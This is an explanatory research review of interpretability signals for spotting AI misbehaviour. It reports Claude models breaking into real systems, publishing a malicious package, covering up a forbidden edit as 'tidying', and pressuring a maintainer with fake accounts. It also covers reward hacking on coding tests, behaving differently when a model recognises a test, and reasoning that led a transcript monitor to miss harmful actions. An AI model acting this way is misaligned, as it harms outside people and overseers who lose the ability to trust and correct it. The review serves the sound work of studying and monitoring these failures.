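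Suppression had similar effects in longer tests, in which another AI model set up scenarios and talked with Claude. When the researchers suppressed the "fake or suspicious content" feature, Claude trained a system on user data marked "Do Not Use" and wrote that it was violating the policy. The strongest effects were well outside the range that random features produced. In these cases, Claude mostly went along with harmful instructions or leading scenarios, and it did not start to pursue harmful goals of its own.

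These experiments show that the directions can control behaviour. They are weaker evidence that the model normally uses them, because pushing against a direction at every token, whether or not the feature was active there, may have taken activations outside their natural range. The researchers therefore also sampled ten unedited responses to each of the 100 honeypots from an earlier copy of the model, and tried to predict the outcome from the four features. On the prompts alone, the features only weakly predicted whether the model would mention a test. They also only weakly predicted misbehaviour among the responses that did not mention one. An alarm built on these features would be wrong too often to use on individual responses.

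The finding came before release. The features helped estimate how much a clean score depended on the model recognising tests, which the outputs alone could not show. They did not reveal the recognition itself, since the model had usually written that it was being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described this work as one of the case studies that influenced the team's turn to practical problems.

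Another method in the card gives some of the same information using only the model's output scores. It exaggerates the difference between a new model and an old one:

amplified logit = new logit + α × (new logit − old logit)

If a token's logit rose from 1 in the old model to 2 in the new one, amplification with α = 1 raises it to 3. With this amplification, Sonnet 4.5 more often mentioned that it was being tested, including in some scenarios where it otherwise would not have done so. Anthropic takes this as a hint that the model may recognise a test even when it is unlikely to mention it.

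The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed most. They call their experiments "far from airtight" and do not treat this as proof that the model was not deceptive. A deception feature that was already active at the start of post-training would not necessarily have become more active, and the SAE might not contain a deception feature at all.

### Claude Mythos Preview

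Features came closer to serving as an alarm in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected organisations in April 2026. An automated system flagged training transcripts in which features reached the 99th percentile of their activity, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the system card's section on white-box analyses, which look inside the model. The SAE's features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

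The system flagged episodes of manipulation, bypassed security and rule-breaking before investigators discovered them, because the features determined which transcripts they read. But a 99th-percentile threshold flags something even if nothing is wrong. If the threshold applied to whole transcripts, ten unrelated features would together flag nearly 10 per cent of them. *White-Box Interpretability* does not report how many flagged transcripts contained real misbehaviour, or how many such transcripts the system missed.

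A search of the text for words about deception might also have found some of the episodes. When the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them, the guilt feature was active on words such as "dishonest". When the model exploited a file-monitoring function called fsmonitor, features for backdoors and malware were active, but the model also described the trick as "sneaky".

An internal signal adds more when the model's account of its actions is misleading. The news site Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes a case in which the model inserted code into a file to give itself permission for a forbidden edit. It then removed the traces and described the removal as innocent tidying. Features for "strategic manipulation" and "concealment" were active at the time. Anthropic also used an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe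 activations in words, which produced the phrase "cleanup to avoid detection". The inserted code was in the transcript, so a careful reader could have become suspicious without the internal evidence, which mainly supported a judgement about the motive.

Anthropic tested some of these features more thoroughly than others. For the cover-ups, *White-Box Interpretability* reports only that the features were active. For destructive actions, such as deleting things the user had not asked the model to delete, researchers used gradient attribution to choose features and then steered with some of them. Moderately increasing features for transgressive actions made the model more likely to take the action, while a large increase made it refuse, apparently because the wrongness of the action had become prominent. A monitor that treated higher activity as greater danger could therefore give its most serious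 warnings when the model was about to refuse.

The researchers also steered the model with emotion vectors, made by comparing its activations on stories about characters with different emotions. Steering with positive emotions reduced deliberation and increased destructive actions, while negative emotions had the opposite effect. Over the five actions before a destructive one, the activity of positive emotions rose from a Cohen's d of 0.25 to 0.6 (the difference between two averages, in standard deviations).

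This is a rare published signal with a measured lead time in a frontier model, but it is weak even just before the destructive action. If the activations are roughly normally distributed, a Cohen's d of 0.6 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.66, and a d of 0.25 to about 0.57.

The activation verbaliser also described the model as treating the situation as a safety test in about 6.5 per cent of audit turns in which the text gave no sign of this. However, the verbaliser can make up details, and the figure does not show whether recognising a test changed what the model did. The SAE results come from early versions of Mythos Preview, so the released model may differ.

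### A warning before the incidents, but not of their severity

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware it was breaking rules when it did so. The system card warned of the right kind of fault, but Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its testing before release had not warned of misalignment as severe as it later found.

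The assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to find a secret on a fictional company's computers. They had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts and the fourth in a set this search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found no further incidents of similar severity.

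Features therefore played no part in the discovery. They also weren't needed to learn what the models had done, because the transcripts recorded every action. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal these actions in any of the four cases.

The internal evidence concerns what the models believed. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation, and Anthropic wanted to know whether the model's activations were consistent with that claim.

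The researchers used the natural language autoencoder and the template lens, or T-lens, neither of which is an SAE. The T-lens compares an activation with the average activation that comes before a given word in ordinary text. When Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly on the T-lens at 11.6 per cent of token positions, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. The model had not written any such words there. The autoencoder's output described the surroundings as real in 44 of the 234 actions (19 per cent) in which the model referred to a simulation.

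These may be signs of unspoken doubt, but both are weak. The T-lens signal appeared nearly three quarters as often in the matched text. The autoencoder's figure has no such comparison, and the word "real" in its descriptions is ambiguous. In one, a "real" Stripe checkout page had loaded, which might mean only that the page worked. Anthropic calls the results inconclusive on their own.

The researchers also interrupted copies of the model to ask whether they might be harming real systems. In 2,430 answers, the copies denied it. The autoencoder repeatedly described 103 of these answers (4 per cent) as rationalising, with phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that these phrases may just describe the text accurately, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

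The researchers also had a comparison group for an unreleased research model that had broken into other organisations' systems. The model usually said that it would not attack a real target, but in 210 answers it then carried on. Ten of these showed the rationalising signal, and the researchers found no reliable signal in answers where the model accepted that the target was real and stopped. If those were the 15 remaining answers to the same question, the comparison is weak evidence that the signal distinguishes the two groups, because at a rate of 10 in 210, a group of 15 would contain no such signal about half the time by chance.

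### What the outputs showed about the same incidents

Experiments on the models' behaviour gave stronger evidence than the internal tools. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly taken new evidence as a sign of a real system in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The model could evidently recognise the signs but interpreted them differently in context.

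The researchers also edited the evidence the model saw and let it continue. Just before it committed to uploading the package, signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged this possibility from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead in roughly 45 per cent of runs either way. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. The model's stated belief therefore influenced its behaviour less than its reasoning suggested. The experiment shows the causal effect of the text given to the model, and it required no access to activations.

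Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when told that its answer was a private note that no operator would read (27 per cent of answers, compared with 13 per cent ordinarily). Anthropic trusts the written reasoning and follow-up answers most, partly because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

A monitor could read the outputs and still miss the problem. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards, and it flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

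*Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone outside Anthropic, speculated that Claude had been rationalising in all three incidents Anthropic had disclosed by then. The post also cites research by the organisation FAR that found that training a model to exploit its grader can stop it from representing this as deception. If something similar happened here, a deception feature could stay inactive while the model did something its developers would call deceptive.

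Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a separate incident in tests by AISI, in which Mythos 5 acted outside the scope of the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the most severe case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. Unlike the four earlier incidents, this one involved an attempt to deceive someone outside the test, which is different from hiding actions from overseers.

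Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident by rebuilding the test as a simulation and questioning the model. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it targeted were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results. Comparing the model's answers with its actions therefore showed the contradiction that Anthropic's internal tools had hinted at.

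### Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In their system card, Anthropic made the models' recognition of tests a regular internal measurement. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes and criticises this measurement.

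For each transcript from an automated audit, an investigator with interpretability tools looks for signs that the model treated the situation as a test. A judge then scores the transcript from 1 to 10, giving 6 or more if the signs are connected to a concrete choice the model made and 2 to 5 if they are weaker or unconnected. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

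The company made these measurements on tests it was already running, so the result can count as a warning about those tests before anyone finds a failure in use. It does not show how much of the recognition was hidden, because the definition covers any recognition that affects a choice, even if the model also mentions it. Some of the 43 per cent may therefore have been obvious from the text. The comparison between models also assumes that the tools work equally well on each.

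The score is a judgement about a connection and does not come from changing anything inside the model. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. Suppression experiments like those on Sonnet 4.5 would be one way to estimate this. Without them, a reader cannot tell whether the clean results among that 43 per cent of transcripts make the model look safer than it is.

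A feature for recognising tests could accompany unusually good behaviour in one setting and unusually bad behaviour in another. When researchers suppressed signs of a test in Sonnet 4.5, it sometimes behaved worse, so recognising tests seems to have improved its scores. Believing that nothing was real seems to have made harmful actions more acceptable to Mythos 5. When Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs. In each of those runs, its reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake.

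Evidence from other recent models suggests that the effect is often small. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has so far had only modest effects on behaviour. Digital Applied (2026), a website that summarised the Fable 5 card, reports a similar result for training. In coding tasks where cheating the grader was a particular risk, about 24 per cent of episodes showed an awareness of being graded, which the model almost never mentioned. This awareness affected how the model presented its work, for example with more hedging, but not the code itself. These are the clearest cases in which reading the outputs would have missed the internal state, but that state had little to do with any serious failure.

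### Why Anthropic changed its priorities

In the December 2026 update, Lindsey says that Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, but now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its two main practical aims are to monitor misalignment that models do not put into words and to find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. The team also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

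One reason is the concern that written reasoning will reveal less in future. Lindsey points out that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The cybersecurity incidents were another reason, because investigators need to explain to the public why a model acted as it did. The explanation often depends on what the model was "thinking" at the time or which part of its context drove the decision. These are natural questions for interpretability, as Lindsey says. But in the September assessment the clearest answers came from editing transcripts and questioning the models, so the incidents are stronger evidence that interpretability tools are needed than that they already work.

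The change also affects which internal signals Anthropic is likely to rely on. The Sonnet 4.5 study depended largely on SAE features, which researchers could suppress one at a time and compare with random ones. The incident investigation used word scores and written descriptions of activations. Descriptions are easier to read than a list of active features, but researchers can't suppress a description directly. To test whether the state it describes affects behaviour, they would first have to find that state in the activations.

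## Can internal signals catch cheating while it is happening?

Internal signals can often catch a model cheating on a coding task before its code runs. In the largest of the experiments below, a small classifier that read the activations of Qwen3-8B caught 92 per cent of cheating attempts and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of other runs. It is less clear how much warning these signals give, because none of these studies reports how many tokens pass between the flag and the cheating.

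Reward hacking is a good test case for internal signals because the final answer can look correct. An agent told to make a failing test pass may delete the test instead of fixing the code, and a grader that checks only the test results will record a success. A broader behavioural test can also miss reward hacking, as it did when the reward-hacking version of GPT-4o scored zero for misalignment. But researchers can usually tell afterwards whether a model cheated, by reading the code or running tests that the model never saw. This lets them collect thousands of labelled examples, which nobody can do for a concealed goal.

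### Attempts and successes

*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 runs in which Qwen3-8B tried to solve competition programming problems. The model had up to three turns per problem and saw some test results after each turn. In some runs it could edit the tests as well as its solution, and in others the tests were read-only. The instructions invited cheating, for example by telling the model to make the tests pass by any means necessary. Without the invitation, the model cheated in only 0.9 per cent of 4,000 runs with read-only tests. With editable tests, removing the phrase about any means necessary made little difference, and the model still cheated in 19.5 per cent of runs.

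OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled most of the runs by examining the final files and the test results, including those from hidden tests. A human auditor, who used a language model to help interpret the code, agreed with 97 per cent of the labels in a sample of 305.

The researchers compared counting any attempted shortcut as a positive case with counting only successful exploits, in which the code passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. Among the training runs with editable tests, 11,003 contained an attempt but only 294 contained a successful exploit, so a detector trained on the narrower definition learns to treat more than 10,000 attempts as negative cases.

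On new problems with editable tests, detectors trained on successful cheating had AUCs between 0.13 and 0.65 for recognising attempts. Six of the seven scored below 0.5, so they usually ranked a cheating attempt below an honest run. When trained on attempts instead, the same detectors had AUCs of at least 0.946. The difference was smaller when the tests were read-only. A developer who labels only successful hacks could therefore build a detector that misses attempts before they succeed.

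### Reading the activations as the code appears

The main live detector that Jiang and colleagues built is a trained probe and does not use an SAE. For each token i that the model writes, it joins the activations from layers 18 and 24 into one vector xᵢ, normalises it, and computes a score:

uᵢ = w·xᵢ + b

A turn's running score is the average of its eight highest token scores so far. A short burst of suspicious activity is therefore enough to raise the alarm, and later honest text cannot lower the score. Turns in this experiment had at most 600 tokens. A much longer response would give harmless text more chances to produce eight high scores.

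The researchers trained the probe on complete turns and then applied it to unfinished ones. The table gives the probe's AUC for distinguishing cheating runs from honest runs on the same problem, so recognising problems that invite cheating cannot raise the score.

| Share of the final turn written | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 | 0.887 | 0.623 |
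| 25% | 0.833 | 0.896 | 0.716 |
| 50% | 0.917 | 0.940 | 0.873 |
| 75% | 0.949 | 0.950 | 0.946 |
| 90% | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.995 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |

The signal is useful halfway through the turn but much stronger near the end. When the tests are read-only, the model usually cheats by writing the expected outputs into its solution, and the probe may improve mainly because more of that code has appeared. Even scores from early in the final turn may come after the model has tried a shortcut in a previous turn, because an average of 52 per cent of the whole run is over by the time the model has written 10 per cent of its final turn. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured time from the end of the turn and not from the start of the shortcut, so their results do not show that the probe can detect cheating before it starts.

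This may matter less to an operator, because the files in this setup run only after the turn is complete, so even an alarm on the last token could stop that turn's code from running. Once the turn was complete, the probe caught 92 per cent of cheating runs at a threshold set to allow 1 per cent false alarms, and 79 per cent at 0.1 per cent. With editable tests, it caught only 71 per cent at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Adding other activation-based scores and simple features of the finished files raised the overall catch rate to 99 per cent. The file features alone had an AUC of 0.985, almost as high as the probe's, but they are available only once the files are finished.

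The probe is also fast. It reads activations the model has already computed, and it took 3.2 milliseconds to score a turn, about an eighth of the time the model needed to generate one token. An alternative that asks the model whether it responded truthfully, then reads its activations, took about 31 to 33 milliseconds and required the model to process several hundred extra tokens.

The probe's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of cheating. Detectors trained without examples of test tampering recognised it with AUCs of only 0.76 to 0.82. On a separate set of programming problems designed to tempt a model into cheating, the main probe's AUC fell to 0.634, while a version that combined the token scores differently had an AUC of 0.917. The two had performed almost equally on the original problems, so a developer would have had no reason from those results to prefer the second version.

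### Different time courses in Llama, Qwen and Falcon

Most current models reason in writing before they act, which gives a monitor more time. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tracked a signal through this reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Falcon3 7B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on ordinary instructions, examples of reward hacking, or mixtures of the two.

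Their monitor is a classifier trained on SAE features. They trained an SAE with 8,000 latents on each of the last four layers, compressed the latents' values into fewer numbers, and fitted a logistic regression to those numbers using labelled data, so the labels determine what the monitor detects.

Each family had its own pattern:

- In Llama, the signal was high early in the reasoning and gradually fell.
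- In Qwen, it rose sharply towards the end.
- In Falcon, it rose late when 5 or 10 per cent of the training examples were hacks, and was more even when the share was higher.

These patterns stayed much the same whether the model reasoned for about 64 tokens or 512. An alarm triggered by a rising signal might therefore work for Qwen but fail for Llama. In the Llama and Falcon copies trained on 5 or 10 per cent hacks, the signal was generally higher when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly, so the two cases may need different thresholds.

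The study does not report how many tokens of warning the signal gives. It averages the signal over many prompts in blocks of 64 tokens and does not mark when a model commits to cheating. If the signal were already high in the first block of a 512-token chain of thought, 448 tokens would remain before the answer. But a high average in that block would not show that a monitor could have flagged each response at that point.

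The classifier's training labels also record which copy of the model produced the activations, the ordinary one or the one trained on hacks, and not whether a particular response cheated. The signal may therefore partly reflect that the model was trained on hacks, which would be true from the first token onwards. Wilhelm and colleagues did compare the monitor's results with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers. On the mixed copies, the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of hacks caught, was between 0.76 and 0.95. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common the hacks were. If four fifths of the responses were hacks, a monitor that flagged everything would score 0.89.

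### A high signal with few hacks

In *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, two of the researchers, Wilhelm and Kao (2026), then put the same monitor into agents, where they could compare the signal with what the model did next. They used a text-based household game and added ways to cheat, such as choosing an easier grader or claiming that a task was complete.

| Qwen copy | Average signal (0 to 1) | Steps with an exploit |
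|---|---|---|
| No hacks in training | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% hacks | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% hacks | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% hacks | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| Only hacks | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The copy with the highest signal rarely cheated, while the copy with the second-highest did so constantly. The copy with the lowest signal cheated more often than the one trained on hacks alone. (The percentages in the last column may be twice the true rates. Elsewhere the paper counts only 184 exploits across all five copies, which fits half the stated rates, as if each exploit had been counted under two headings. The contrast between the copies would remain.)

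Wilhelm and Kao conclude that a high signal indicates a general inclination to exploit, which the model acts on only when the situation gives it an opportunity. They also found no general tendency for the signal to rise before a risky action.

The signal was still somewhat useful for predicting whether the next step would be an exploit. Used alone, it had an AUC of 0.769, and flagging the 20 per cent of steps with the highest predicted risk would have caught 68 per cent of the exploits. But only about one in twelve flagged steps would have been followed by an exploit. If the 184 exploits were distributed as the table suggests, about three quarters came from the copy trained on 50 per cent hacks, so a predictor could do fairly well just by recognising that copy.

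The signal alone was barely better than guessing for a broader class of bad actions that included invalid moves, with an AUC of 0.565. Adding the model's uncertainty about its next token and facts about the situation, such as the previous action, raised this to 0.667. Subtracting the hacking direction from the activations reduced cheating in some of the mixed copies, but not reliably enough for Wilhelm and Kao to recommend it as a safeguard.

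### Spikes before the edit, and a causal test

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest causal test of an internal signal of cheating in progress. It studied a larger model, Qwen3.5-27B, on programming tasks with tests that contradicted each other, so no honest solution could pass. The model could use tools and work for up to 120 turns.

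A language model marked the transcript sentences in which the agent headed towards a hack and those in which it declined to hack. For each kind of sentence, the researchers compared the average activations with those of the other sentences in the same run, which gave them two directions. They scaled both to length 1 and subtracted the "decline" direction from the "hack" direction to get a single direction, u. Their monitor is therefore also built from labelled examples, not from SAE features.

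Readings along u became volatile before the model wrote about hacking or carried out a hack. The highest reading in a window of recent tokens predicted a hacking edit better than the average did. Averaging can hide a brief spike. For example, if a score is 0.2 for most of a 512-token chain of thought but reaches 1 for 20 tokens, the average is only 0.23. Wilhelm and colleagues based their monitor's decisions on the average over the whole chain of thought, so it could miss such a spike. Jiang and colleagues designed their probe to keep the highest scores.

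Meek and colleagues then tested whether limiting the spikes would prevent the cheating. At layer 35, they applied this rule to every token of the model's reasoning:

h ← h − max(0, u·h − τ)u

Here h is the vector of activations and τ is the highest reading allowed. With τ = −8, a token's reading of −3 drops to −8, while a reading of −10 stays the same. Each setting ran 60 times on impossible tasks and 60 times on the original, solvable versions.

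| Highest reading allowed | Hacked an impossible task | Submitted honestly | Solved an ordinary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| 0 | 10% | 67% | 75% |
| −4 | 5% | 78% | 77% |
| −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| −12 | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |

The direction can clearly control hacking. Success on ordinary tasks stayed nearly constant, so the limit probably does not simply damage the model. The result is also some evidence that the model uses this direction, or something closely related, when it hacks. This evidence is limited because the researchers did not compare u with a random direction. Also, in the sentences where the model declined to hack, it often decided to stop and submit a failing solution, so pushing against u makes it more willing to finish. Some of the fall in hacking may therefore come from giving up sooner on tasks that cannot be solved.

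The same direction affected honesty in an unrelated setting. Meek and colleagues had the model write short stories in which the main character faces an awkward question. Without steering, the character lied in about 33 per cent of 120 stories. Strong steering towards hacking raised this to about 56 per cent, and equally strong steering the other way lowered it to about 27 per cent. Meek and colleagues adapted the test from a September 2026 study by Bergen and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that sells monitoring tools, in which a model steered towards hacking wrote stories about someone taking a test. The words most closely associated with u include "disguised" and "trick". If u represents trickery in general, a monitor based on it might also react when a user asks for a story about a con artist.

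Instructions worked about as well as the intervention. Adding a list of principles against cheating to the prompt reduced hacking to 2 per cent, and the model solved 77 per cent of ordinary tasks. However, one line from the user telling the model to ignore such rules undid most of the improvement.

### What companies have deployed

Activation probes were already in use by the time most of these papers appeared. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published at the end of October, describes the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. Probes form the first layer, called layer 0. They are followed by a model that reviews activity, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response.

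Low cost is a good reason to use probes as the first check. A separate model that checks every exchange can double the cost of running a system if it is about as capable as the model it monitors, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest on LessWrong. A probe adds almost nothing because it reads activations the model has already computed. The digest describes two pieces of work that combine probes with language-model classifiers, one from Anthropic and one from Google DeepMind. Both were aimed at misuse, in which a user tries to get harmful help from the model. Misuse is a different problem from cheating on the model's own initiative, and developers can write examples of misuse much more easily.

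These deployed monitors are mostly trained probes, so their use is evidence that activations are useful for monitoring, but not that SAE features are. Training a model against a monitor can also weaken the monitor, so error rates measured before such training may not hold afterwards.

### What an alarm gains from causal tests

If a causal test shows that changing an internal signal reduces cheating, an operator can respond to a warning by correcting the model instead of stopping it. Stopping the agent at every false alarm would interrupt honest work. Meek and colleagues' rule makes a small correction whenever the reading is too high, and the model continues. The number of ordinary tasks it solved hardly changed, so unnecessary corrections seem to do little harm. A probe that has only been shown to predict cheating can't be relied on for such corrections, because pushing against its direction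 might do nothing or make matters worse.

Causal evidence also gives a limited reason to trust the alarm on kinds of cheating that nobody has labelled. Steering with the direction from the coding tasks reduced hacking on a set of written tasks from 42 to 28 per cent. This suggests that the direction captures more than the appearance of hard-coded test answers, but the researchers had to choose a new steering strength for the written tasks.

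Steering cannot show how often the alarm is wrong. Jiang and colleagues checked their main probe on runs without the strongest invitations to cheat, using the threshold that had given a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The probe wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of honest runs when the tests were read-only and 3.0 per cent when they were editable. In the read-only runs, where cheating was rare, it would have raised roughly 27 real alarms and 4 false ones. That is a good result, but they had to label all 4,000 runs to know it.

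Even at a low rate per turn, false alarms add up over a long task, and Meek and colleagues allowed up to 120 turns. Measuring lead time would also require marking where each cheating attempt starts in the transcript.

Neither monitor yet has both kinds of evidence. Jiang and colleagues measured their probe's errors carefully but did not test whether changing the activations it reads would change the cheating. Meek and colleagues showed that their direction affects cheating, but monitoring was not their focus and they give no false-alarm rate. Jiang and colleagues' probe is the better choice for deciding when to halt an agent because its errors have been measured, provided that someone measures them again on the tasks the agent will do.

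## Do features keep their meaning on new inputs and after further training?

Features often keep only part of their meaning on new inputs, and further training can change what activates them. A feature's label usually comes from the passages that activate it most strongly, so a developer who uses the feature as a warning relies on the label also being right for text that nobody examined, and perhaps for a later version of the model. Jiang and colleagues' cheating probe lost much of its accuracy on an unfamiliar set of programming problems, even though it was trained on thousands of labelled runs.

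### Features that respond to wording

A feature may respond to words that usually accompany a behaviour rather than to the behaviour itself. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this for reasoning in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They ran short excerpts of written-out reasoning and of ordinary web text through six open-weight models and ranked SAE features by how much more strongly they fired on the reasoning. They kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. An auditor with examples of honest and deceptive text might look for a "deception" feature in the same way.

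The researchers then inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens into the ordinary text. Depending on the combination, this noticeably raised the activation of 45 to 90 per cent of the features. That range includes small effects and counts the strongest result from several ways of inserting the tokens. In the 14 combinations that covered the main models, 23 to 66 of the 100 features showed a large effect (a rise of at least 0.8 standard deviations).

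Features that had not reacted to the inserted words went through a harder test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposed an explanation of what each feature responded to and wrote two kinds of counterexample. One was text without reasoning that raised the feature's activation to at least half its highest value on the original reasoning samples. The other was a rewording of real reasoning that kept the activation below a twentieth of that value. None of the 248 features passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given", and their activation stayed low when the same reasoning began differently.

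Ma and colleagues suggest that the SAE's sparsity penalty encourages this. Suppose the activations on reasoning text are

h = a·v₁ + b·g

where v₁ is the direction of a cue word that appears every time, and g is random variation spread evenly over k − 1 other directions, because the same reasoning can take many forms. They show that, even with a perfect dictionary, the expected squared length that the SAE keeps from the second part is at most

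b² √(2/π) e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

With a = b = 1, a penalty of λ = 0.5 and 64 other directions, the cue keeps a strength of 0.75. Since u is 2, the SAE keeps at most about 5 per cent of the variation, because each of the 64 parts is usually too small to outweigh its penalty. This simplified model covers what an SAE does with one activation and leaves out how the SAE learns its dictionary.

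The counterexamples show that these features can misclassify text, but not how often they would misclassify ordinary text. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples for each feature, and a feature that fires on "Let's break down" may still separate most reasoning from most other text. The excerpts were also only 64 tokens long, so the search could have missed features that depend on a longer argument. The features may still be important to the model. Ma and colleagues describe the effects of steering with three of them as minimal, but strong steering with one lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent.

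A warning feature's reliance on wording matters most when the model's wording can change while the fault remains. A model trained to conceal a goal, or just to write in a different style, might stop using the phrases that activate the feature.

### Features that stay silent

Examining only the passages that activate a feature won't reveal similar passages that fail to activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) collected 15 passages that activated each feature and asked a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to write ten more of the same kind. They didn't give the model a description of the feature, because an inaccurate one could have made a good feature look unreliable. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

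They applied the method to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the middle of Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 whose meaning was clearest by an automated test of their labels, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Ten passages give only a rough estimate for any one feature, but chance cannot account for so many low scores. If every feature really fired on 90 per cent of fitting passages, only about two of the 1,347 would fire on half or fewer of their ten.

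To check whether the new passages were poor imitations, human judges compared some of them with the originals without knowing where each came from. They rated 79 per cent of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its usual examples, compared with 83 per cent of passages that did activate it. The low scores therefore mostly reflect features failing to activate on text that fits them. However, three of the eight clearly labelled features that scored zero may have failed to activate because the new passages began with the relevant words, leaving no earlier context.

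Feature absorption is one known reason a latent fails to fire on a relevant input. An SAE may have one latent for mathematics and another for algebra, and the sparsity penalty discourages using both at once. The mathematics latent may then stay off whenever the algebra latent fires. In the same way, a general latent for deception could stay off on a false financial report because a narrower latent for accounting fraud fires instead.

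Sensitivity seems to fall as dictionaries get larger. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in SAEs with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues found the same trend across seven types of SAE. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent for an unusual fault, but that latent may miss more cases of it.

These averages probably make the features that matter most for hidden failures look better than they are. The researchers tested only features that fired at least 15 times in two million tokens and still fired when the surrounding text was shortened. In the million-latent SAEs, this excluded 79 per cent of the features. A feature for a rare fault, or for one that becomes apparent only over a long conversation, would probably have been excluded.

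### Labels that do not predict the effect of steering

A label can correctly describe when a feature fires but mislead about what changing the feature will do. Researchers often check a label by steering with the feature at a single strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that this test is too narrow. They propose a grid that varies the strength and compares steering with one feature to steering with several together and to steering with random directions.

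The paper's clearest example is a feature in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B that fires when the model points out that it is an AI and compares itself with humans. When asked questions such as what fascinates it, the unsteered model included a disclaimer about being an AI in 97 per cent of its answers and used a collective "we" in 6 per cent. Steering against the feature, with a vector about a quarter as long as the residual stream vector, reduced disclaimers to 61 per cent, as the feature's label would suggest. But every answer now used "we", which the label gave no reason to expect. The text was as varied as before, so the model had not simply broken down.

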